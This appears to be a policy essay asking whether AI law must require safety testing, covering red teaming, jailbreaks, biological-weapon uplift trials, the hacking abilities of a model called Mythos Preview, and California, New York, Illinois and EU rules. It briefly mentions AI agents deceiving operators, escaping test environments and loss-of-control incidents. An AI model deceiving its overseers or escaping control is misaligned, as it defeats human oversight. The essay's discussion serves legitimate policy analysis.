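# Must Any Sensible AI Law Require Safety Testing?

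## What safety testing of an AI model is and why the law is involved

Safety testing of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a structured attempt to find out whether the model can do something dangerous, whether it tends to, and whether its safeguards work. So far, developers have tested their most capable models largely by choice. Legislators are now deciding how much testing to require, who should do it, and what should happen when a model does badly.

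Supporters of a legal duty to test often present it as the least a law could contain. In a September 2026 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other advocacy groups asked US Senate leaders for binding federal standards and independent evaluation of advanced models, calling these safeguards "the minimum threshold" for a federal law. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert interviewed for Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), thought there was bipartisan support for safety requirements and perhaps for required independent testing.

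Critics reply that a government with the power to test models can easily end up deciding who may release them. Dean Ball, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), argued that a presidential order of June 2026 set up a voluntary testing programme but had in practice created a licensing regime. The administration had since revoked public access to Anthropic's model Fable and had apparently asked OpenAI to confine GPT-5.6 to a few US companies, yet "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed".

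### Frontier models

The dispute is mainly about frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable at a given time. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Lawmakers usually identify these models by the computing power or money used to train them, or by their performance on tests.

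Frontier models are hard to test largely because they are general-purpose. Someone testing a car seat or a heart monitor starts from what the product is for, but a frontier model has no single purpose. Its abilities also vary with the wording of a request and with the tools and other software that users connect to it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, conclude that developers have to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and that the methods for anticipating misuse are still immature.

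In practice, testers choose a few dangers in advance and look for those. Anthropic tested its Claude Opus 4.8 model for three under its own safety policy: help with chemical and biological weapons, automation of AI research, and "high-stakes misalignment", which roughly means serious harm from a model acting against its developer's intentions. The results are in the model's *System Card* (2026), the document in which a developer describes how it tested a new model and what it found. Ziosi and colleagues describe the use of such documents as uneven, and add that most organisations do not systematically examine how people might misuse a system.

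### What counts as a release

Most people use a frontier model through an app or a programming interface. The model stays on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can change or withdraw it. A developer can also limit access to selected customers, or publish the model's weights, which are its trained parameters. Once the weights are published, anyone can download, run and modify the model, and nobody can recall it. The developer's own staff may already be using the model for their work before any release.

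A developer can release one model in more than one of these forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single underlying model in two configurations. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, differed greatly in cybersecurity. When Fable 5's classifiers (programs that screen requests) detected cybersecurity work, they passed it to the older Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on those tasks. Mythos 5 scored far higher in Anthropic's tests of skills such as writing code to exploit software flaws. A claim that "the model" is safe to release therefore means little unless the developer specifies which configuration it means and who will get it.

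A law that requires testing before release does not easily cover a model's use inside the company that built it. Crash-testing a car before it is sold is early enough because the main risk falls on the buyer. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, argues that this reasoning fails for frontier AI because harm can begin while a model is still in-house. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs another evaluator, Apollo Research, went further in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026): "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". Some evaluators therefore want outside testing during training. The groups that wrote to the Senate had a similar worry, and complained that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents involving unreleased models. If these evaluators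 and groups are right, a company could fully comply with a duty to test "before release" and still test too late to prevent harm.

### What testers do

Some tests measure whether a model can do dangerous things. Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv with about 45 employees, runs such tests for cybersecurity. According to The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, its staff typically tell a model that the setting is safe and instruct it to carry out a cyberattack inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that often has no internet connection. A round of testing takes days or weeks.

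Tests of behaviour instead examine what a model tends to do with its abilities. A model might be able to deceive its user but never do it. Anthropic uses an automated assessment to look for misaligned behaviour, including deceiving users and cooperating with those who want to misuse the model. Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 showed a low level of such behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8.

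In red teaming, testers attack a model's safeguards by acting as malicious users. They look for jailbreaks, which are prompts or sequences of prompts that get the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

Red teaming tests a model's safeguards and so needs them switched on, while ability testing needs them off, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that an outsider who has only the commercial product cannot reliably find the upper limit of its abilities, and cannot test it at all before release. The developer holds the version without safeguards and decides who may have access to it.

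### An example: biological weapons

The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a safety test that Anthropic ran for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Groups of eight to ten people, hired through two contracting firms, had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other participants could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders at the professional services firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric that followed the key steps towards such a weapon. The difference between the two groups' scores is the "uplift", the help that the model adds to what people could manage without it.

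Anthropic considered the trial alongside other tests, including red teaming by experts, virology tasks and attempts to get around the screening of DNA orders. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that the company could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the degree of help its policy treats as dangerous, so it released the model under stricter safeguards. The tests had not shown that the model was dangerous, but under Anthropic's own rules, failing to show that it was safe enough for the ordinary safeguards was sufficient reason to use the stricter ones.

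By 2026 the question had become harder. Anthropic now assumes that its strongest models can help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It tests for the next threshold, "CB-2", which concerns novel weapons. In MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers explain that the company has to establish whether a model can replace expert researchers, or speed them up meaningfully, so that a well-funded team no longer needs their very rare skills. Anthropic uses both human-run and automated tests for this. The newest automated test that the reviewers knew of, a task in designing RNA sequences, first appeared in the Opus 4.8 system card in May 2026.

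Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The decision depended on how the company's staff interpreted the test scores.

When the Future of Life Institute compared seven AI developers in July 2025, it credited Anthropic with one such trial on human participants and found none at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI.

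### Who tests

Developers do most of the testing themselves but also bring in outsiders, on terms that vary a good deal. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists three arrangements: independent evaluations in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, reviews of OpenAI's own methods, and sessions in which specialists try the model on real tasks from their field.

METR, Apollo Research and Irregular are among the private evaluators. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two evaluations that METR published in 2026, one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and one of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR did each in partnership with the developer. The field is small and closely connected. METR has worked with five large developers, which have given it model access and computing credits. It is also a partner of the British government's testing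 body and gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office.

The two government bodies that matter most here are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute. CAISI evaluates frontier models for the American government. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025 (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025, *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models*).

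These outsiders can test an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access, and developers have often given little. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access, in which testers question a model and read its answers, from grey-box access to some of its internal workings and white-box access to all of them. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access. Their time is also limited. Some assessments last more than twenty working days, but Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

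Cost also limits safety testing. One evaluator told Axios that responsibly testing whether models can exploit unpublished software flaws would require buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

### Why the law comes in

Outside testers therefore currently depend on developers' permission. Brundage and colleagues say that developers grant deeper access through individual contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and can influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. A company that finds testing slow or embarrassing can do less of it. Brundage and colleagues doubt that companies can credibly assess themselves, given how that has gone in other industries. They propose audits, which are outside checks on a company's safety claims and practices as a whole,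 and so are broader than tests of one model. Anthropic, itself an AI developer, argues in *Third-party testing* that testing will have to apply to everyone who develops frontier systems, much as it does in food, medicine, cars and aerospace.

There is also a case for the government doing some of the testing itself. In October 2026 Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed "continuous" testing by government and third parties. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide said that tests concerning biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while a private evaluator might be well placed to test whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from a test environment.

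But it may be a short step from a government testing models to it deciding which ones can be released. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed that developers at first share models voluntarily with a standards body for up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had been shown to work, models would have to pass it before being deployed in the US market. Marcus, who has argued for such testing since 2023, welcomed the plan in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*. The tests could be the same in both phases, but in the second, failing one would keep a model off the market. Ball believes the shift to required approval has already begun without any statute.

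Lawmakers took up safety testing after companies did, though *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) had already listed licensing as an option. Companies began publishing voluntary safety protocols in September 2023, and sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In 2025, the European Union's rules for general-purpose models took effect, accompanied by a Code of Practice, and American states were passing their own laws. The White House released a legislative framework in March 2026 and an executive order on voluntary testing in June, according to the Hoover Institution. A bipartisan House draft also appeared in June (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, a departing White House adviser ruled out formal licensing (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says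 Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026). In September, OpenAI called for mandatory rules (Stanciuc, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, 2026), and a Senate draft included a power to block models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Cantwell's framework followed in October.

These proposals all raise two questions. The first is whether a law on frontier AI can be sensible without requiring safety tests, perhaps because some other rule could achieve the same purpose. The second is whether required testing is as uncontroversial as its supporters say once it is clear who would test the models and what would happen to one that failed.

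## Six different rules that are called safety testing

Legislators, companies and reporters use "safety testing" for laws that work in different ways. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026), an entry in a database of technology regulation, lists a new Illinois law under the heading "Testing requirement". The law requires large developers to publish how they assess their models and to hire an auditor every year. It does not require any specific test, and a developer could still release a model that did badly when assessed.

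AI safety testing laws differ in who must test, who learns the result and who can stop a release. Six rules need separate names: a self-testing duty, a disclosure duty, an independent testing duty, a government access duty, an approval requirement and a blocking power. A single statute can contain several.

### One model under six rules

Suppose a large developer finishes a model on 1 March and plans to release it on 1 April. In the company's own tests, run without safeguards, the model breaks into simulated hospital networks more often than the staff expected. They have since added safeguards that they believe, but are not certain, will stop most attackers.

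A self-testing duty requires the developer to test its own model, but the developer does not have to tell anyone what it finds. In this case the company must finish its tests by 1 April. It has already run them, so it has complied and may release the model whatever the results. Legislators can add a duty to reduce any risks the tests reveal, but a law that requires only testing does not include one.

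A disclosure duty requires the developer to publish or report how it tests and what it found, whether or not the law says which tests to run. By 1 April the company must give the public, or an agency, an account of the hospital attacks. It may then release the model and nobody can stop it, although some customers may reconsider. A company that had run no tests could satisfy the weakest disclosure duty by saying so, but it would violate a self-testing duty.

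An independent testing duty requires someone other than the developer to test the model. The company would need to find a tester early in March to leave time for the work, and might have to hand over the version without safeguards. The tester and the company learn the result, and the statute determines whether anyone else does. If the tester confirms that the model can attack hospitals, the company may still release it on 1 April, because the law requires only a test. A law that also required the model to pass would be an approval requirement, with a private body as the approver.

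A government access duty requires the developer to give state evaluators the model, usually before release. Suppose the law allows them 30 days, the longest period in Demis Hassabis's plan for voluntary sharing. The company must deliver the model by 2 March to keep its release date. The officials may find more than the company did, and the public may hear nothing about it. After the 30 days, the company may release the model whatever the officials found, and they can only try to persuade it not to.

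Under an approval requirement, also called licensing or preclearance, the company may not release the model until an authority or an authorised tester has cleared it. If the company applies in March and the authority has refused or not finished by 1 April, the model stays unreleased, because the authority now controls when release is allowed.

A blocking power lets the government stop or reverse a release, but the developer can proceed unless the government uses it. The company can therefore release on 1 April if no order has arrived. If an order came on 10 April, the company would have to cut off its customers, but that would achieve little if it had already published the model's weights. A blocking power does not itself require any testing. Officials can't act on the hospital attacks unless they learn about them, so the power is of little use without a disclosure or access duty.

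An official who is sure that a model is dangerous can keep it off the market with either an approval requirement or a blocking power. The rules have different effects when the official is unsure or busy. An understaffed agency delays every model under an approval requirement and lets every model through under a blocking power. The details of a law can narrow this gap. An approval law that treats 30 days of silence as consent works much like a blocking power. If officials may block a release on almost any ground, a cautious company will ask them first, even though no law requires it to.

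### How an audit differs from a test

In an audit, an outsider checks whether a company follows its own safety procedures or the law's. An auditor at the imaginary company would look for records that it ran the tests it had promised, and would find out who saw the results and who approved the release. The auditor would not need to test the model in a simulated hospital.

California now has a similar legal definition. The bill text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company has put in place for an AI model and needs in order to comply with state law. The audit covers the company's conduct directly and the model only indirectly.

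A company could therefore pass an audit and release a dangerous model if it followed lax procedures, or fail with a harmless model because it skipped a step. But an audit can reveal that a company ignored an alarming test result, which a test cannot. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would also cover a company's safety claims, which California's do not.

### Which laws require which rule

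By these definitions, the American state laws are mainly disclosure laws. The EU's AI Act is the only law below that directly requires developers to test.

| Law | Self-testing | Disclosure | Independent testing | Government access | Approval | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Only through the developer's own framework | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Only through the developer's own framework | Yes | No | No | No, but developers must register | No |
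| Illinois SB 315, in stages from 2027 | Only through the developer's own framework | Yes | No, but a yearly audit from 2028 | No | No, but developers must register | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | No | No, outside assessment is optional | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, Article 55 | Mainly to the regulator | Only in the voluntary Code, with exceptions | At the Commission's request | No | Yes, after an evaluation |

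### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) described it as imposing "disclosure, reporting, and transparency obligations", and the text supports that description. In its findings, the legislature said it intended "to create more transparency" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It also found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

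The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" describing its approach to ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses whether a model has reached them, uses outside assessors, and takes the results into account when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house.

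SB 53 pushes large developers towards testing, because a framework with no method for assessing capabilities would be unlikely to satisfy the law. But it does not specify a test or a passing score, so developers choose their own tests and thresholds. They must also describe their approach to using third parties, though the law does not require them to use any.

A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk under its framework, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical,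 biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A developer below the revenue line must publish only basic facts, such as the release date, intended uses and supported languages. It need not publish any test results, even if its model is just as capable.

Suppose the imaginary company is a large developer in California, and the hospital attacks are serious enough to count as a catastrophic risk. It does not have to tell anyone on 1 March. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but the definition covers actual harm and a model deceiving its developer outside a test, so a bad test score does not count. If employees are already using the model, the company must include any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use in a summary it sends to the state's Office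 of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Otherwise its first deadline is the day of release. It may redact details that would help attackers if it describes what kind of material it removed and why, and keeps the full version for five years.

The company may then release the model, unless its own framework prohibits it. Suppose the company promised in its framework not to release any model with this ability until outside experts had approved the safeguards. Releasing the model on 1 April without that approval would break the law, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. The state attorney general could sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. SB 53 itself gives no official the power to halt the release.

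The company could also change its promise. The law gives the developer 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and justify it. As worded, the law would let the company lower its standard on 31 March, release the model on 1 April and explain the change by 30 April, so long as it made no materially false or misleading statement about its compliance in the meantime. SB 53 turns a voluntary commitment into a legal duty, but the developer decides how strict that duty is and can revise it.

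### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows SB 53, with the same computing and revenue thresholds. It is slightly stricter in places. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California's need only describe how the developer "approaches" it. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and a repeated violation can cost up to $3 million. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services may consider further reporting and publication rules. For the imaginary company, the outcome on 1 April is still the same as in California.

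One clause of the New York law resembles an approval requirement, but it only requires companies to register and lets them choose which models to release. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. The statement must give the company's name, addresses, main owners and contact people, and the office can ask for more information. Nothing in the clause lets officials reject a filing because a model did badly on a test. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

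Illinois has the same kind of registration, with yearly renewal. Its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three state laws as versions of one template and calls the independent audit the most notable Illinois addition. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, consider the audit a significant step beyond the other two states. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the step as a move from transparency to "independent verification".

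The audit in the Illinois bill is narrower than the phrase "safety testing" may suggest. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as engrossed, requires large developers to have a framework from 1 January 2028. From the same date, or 90 days after first qualifying as large if that is later, a developer must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency reports. The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls.

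To protect the auditor's independence, the bill bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience working with people who know frontier model safety, and gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. A federal law can replace the Illinois one only if it requires comparable audits.

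An auditor might decide to test the model to check a claim in a transparency report, but the bill does not require this. The audit also does not have to come before a release. If the imaginary company finished its model on 1 March 2028, it could release the model on 1 April and receive that year's audit report months later. If the report showed that the company had broken its own framework, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation, but the model would already be in use.

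### California's two laws on outside assessors

In September 2026 California's governor signed two further bills about the people who assess AI. SB 813 concerns "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI models' risks. By 1 January 2028 a state agency must work out how they can apply for official designation, what competence and independence they need, and when they should lose the designation. Applicants must state the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. These organisations could therefore test models as well as audit procedures.

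Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), companies do not need an audit, or to use a designated organisation, to develop, deploy or operate an AI system. Senator McNerney's office, speaking for the bill's author, welcomed the law as establishing "independent, third-party evaluations". The same announcement calls the arrangement a "voluntary flexible framework", which better describes what a company must do. A company may still have a reason to volunteer, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case.

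Earlier drafts of the bill went further. In one version, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private organisations designated by the attorney general would have certified AI models as safe and withdrawn certificates from models that fell short. In a lawsuit over injury or property damage, the developer of a certified model would have started with a presumption that it had taken reasonable care. The legislature dropped both the certificates and the presumption.

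AB 1405, the other bill, regulates auditors. The state must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or carry out a covered AI audit in California without registering. An auditor may not review its own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. The auditor's report must list any gaps in the evidence or access it had. AB 1405 does not require any developer to get an audit, and neither does SB 53.

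### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to test them. The Act presumes that this class includes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the California and New York laws. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. It must also conduct and document adversarial testing, roughly equivalent to red teaming, to identify and reduce systemic risks. Further duties cover risk mitigation, serious incidents and cybersecurity. Cooley groups parts of the Act with the two state laws as rules under which developers generally "assess and disclose" how they manage risk, but that description understates Article 55's testing duty.

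Article 55 does not specify who carries out the tests. The Act's recitals, which explain its provisions without adding duties, mention both internal and independent external testing. They also state that models should be evaluated, particularly before they first go on the market. The provider must keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it on request to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. The public has no general right to see it.

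The Code of Practice of July 2025 fills in much of the detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show by other means that it has. Signatories agree to give the AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market, with some allowance for delay. They also agree to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar in safety to one that has already been through the process or they have searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. They may go ahead only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable under criteria they set themselves, so the company makes the first decision about a worrying result, as it does under SB 53.

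In Europe, the imaginary company must have tested the model and documented the hospital attacks. If it has signed the Code, it must normally also have brought in an outside evaluator, concluded that the remaining risk is acceptable, and reported to the AI Office by 1 April. It may release the model that day without waiting for a reply.

The Commission can intervene afterwards. Under Article 92, it may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it may require access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. Under Article 93, it may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU therefore requires providers to test their own models and allows the government to demand access to them and block them,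 but it does not require approval for these models.

These powers came later than the duties. Article 55 began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Act as adopted delayed fines on providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. During that first year, a provider that skipped the tests would have broken the law without risking a fine under the Act. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

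## The argument that a sensible AI law must require testing

The EU's AI Act directly requires developers to test their most capable models, while the American state laws mostly hold developers to whatever testing they have promised. Someone who thinks the American laws are deficient for that reason has to show more than that testing is useful. The argument needs five premises:

1. Some AI models can cause severe harm.
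2. Nobody can tell from a model's design which dangerous abilities it has, so someone has to test for them.
3. Without a legal duty, some developers will test too little, too late or in secret.
4. If the law required tests, the results would change what developers or governments do.
5. No other legal tool can do the same job.

Anyone who accepts all five premises should conclude that a law meant to prevent severe harm from frontier models has to require testing. The first four support only the weaker conclusion that a testing duty would help. The claim that testing is necessary depends on the fifth, and therefore on how much liability, disclosure and other rules could achieve without a testing duty. The argument leaves open who should run the tests and whether a bad result should stop a release.

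### Some models can cause severe harm

The best-documented danger is hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that turned out to be unusually good at it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and could write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to make a system do something it shouldn't. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training left the model searching overnight for a way to run their own code on someone else's machine, and had a working exploit by morning.

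Carlini and colleagues work for Anthropic, but the British government's testers also found a clear advance. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The testers estimate that this would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone gives it access, but that it is not yet known whether it could attack well-defended ones.

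The think tank IAPS, in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, urged policymakers to treat such abilities as a national security risk requiring urgent action. Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, points out that the International AI Safety Report discussed AI cyberattacks in largely hypothetical terms in 2025, but its 2026 edition described real ones, including semi-autonomous attacks by state-level actors.

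But sceptics reasonably pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, and that OpenAI launched it without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traced part of this match to flawed comparisons. Some used an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the April one, and others used benchmarks on which both models were already near the maximum score. This answers the claim that the two models were equal, but GPT-5.5 was still a strong hacking model by the standards of the time, and its launch caused no disaster.

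Daniel Castro argues in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that the remedy is better security, because attackers already break into badly maintained systems without advanced AI. The NotPetya malware used no AI and did about $10 billion of damage in 2017. That supports Castro, but it also shows how much harm a capable attacker can do to weakly defended networks, the kind that Mythos Preview could take over.

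In the model's system card, Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks remained low, which was a milder assessment than the reaction to the model. It expected the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons to stay low, "with substantial uncertainty", even if everyone had access. The premise is therefore well supported if "severe harm" includes costly attacks on poorly defended networks, but it is still partly a forecast if the term means mass casualties.

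### Dangerous abilities have to be found by testing

According to Carlini and colleagues, the ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to write exploits came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, not from explicit training. Only a month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

One experiment shows how abrupt the change was. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, all of which Mozilla later fixed. Anthropic's researchers asked it to turn them into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and got partway on 29 more. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, the researchers graded the crashes each model caused on a scale from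 1 (basic) to 5 (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets.

A regulator who had read only a description of how Anthropic trained the model would have expected it to be a better programmer. Laws that identify frontier models by computing power don't solve this problem. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that governments use computing power as a stand-in for what a model can do because people often learn that only after training, or even after deployment. Officials can use the threshold to decide which models to examine more closely, but someone still has to examine them.

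Forecasters could partly have predicted Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-writing, into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. A forecaster who extended the trend would have expected exploit-writing at this level by about November 2026, so the surprise was mainly in the timing. But that forecast would itself have relied on test results, and a government that had planned its defences around it would have been more than half a year late.

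Epoch AI was much less sure how far the model had improved at finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them. Anthropic had shared Mythos Preview with organisations that maintain important software, and the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 major organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching. In curl, heavily audited software that several AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

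Two months after the announcement, outsiders with access to all the public evidence could measure one half of the jump but not the other. The British testers had a similar difficulty. Mythos Preview kept improving up to the largest computing budget they gave it, so its score partly reflected the budget. A single score can therefore be a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve, even apart from the wider doubts about what test results establish.

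The first half of the premise is well supported, since even the developer learned how dangerous the model was by testing it. The second half needs a small correction. Testing is the best way to find a dangerous ability before release, but testers can miss one or misjudge how strong it is, and some abilities will be discovered only when people use the model.

### Some developers will test too little, too late or in secret

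The leading companies test their models, but the argument depends on whether every developer at or near the frontier would test well, and openly enough for others to check, if the law didn't require it.

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine developers on evidence up to 3 June. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received Cs, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, and the grades also cover matters such as governance, so the specific findings are better evidence than the grades. xAI had published no data on whether its models could carry out AI research, and had no procedure linking a dangerous test result to a decision about release. DeepSeek, Alibaba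 Cloud and Z.ai had no published safety framework. In a separate comparison of four leading models, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that two models' safeguards held, while the other two models' safeguards could be broken cheaply.

Some companies have published safety reports only after releasing their models. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model and its tests, some weeks later. It justified the delay by saying that the first version was experimental. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August. In both cases, customers were using the model before outsiders could find out how the company had tested it, though a late report does not prove that the tests were late. The reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* advised OpenAI to assess the risks of in-house use before its staff adopt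 a model widely.

Secrecy is the most widespread of the three problems. Developers averaged 40 out of 100 in 2025 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much they disclose. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) cite that figure and add that companies almost never publish the full protocol of a red-teaming exercise. They regard the Mythos Preview release as the most cooperative case so far, but even there Anthropic redacted important parts of its risk report and outsiders could not repeat the main tests.

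*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces the 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards. Developers ran 68% of them themselves. The same few outside testers appeared repeatedly, and some received money from the developers whose models they helped evaluate. Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers also tend to get little time and limited access. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* goes further, saying that safety claims about AI rest "entirely" on tests by the company or by testers it has chosen.

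The claim that any sensible AI law must require testing is too strong. Gray Swan, a testing company, runs its own benchmarks on new models and publishes every result, though no law requires it to. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 78 model reports by November 2026, including one on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators. Castro notes that most major American developers had already joined voluntary testing and had generally not objected to giving the government access. If voluntary testing is growing this fast, a legal duty to test may add little except paperwork.

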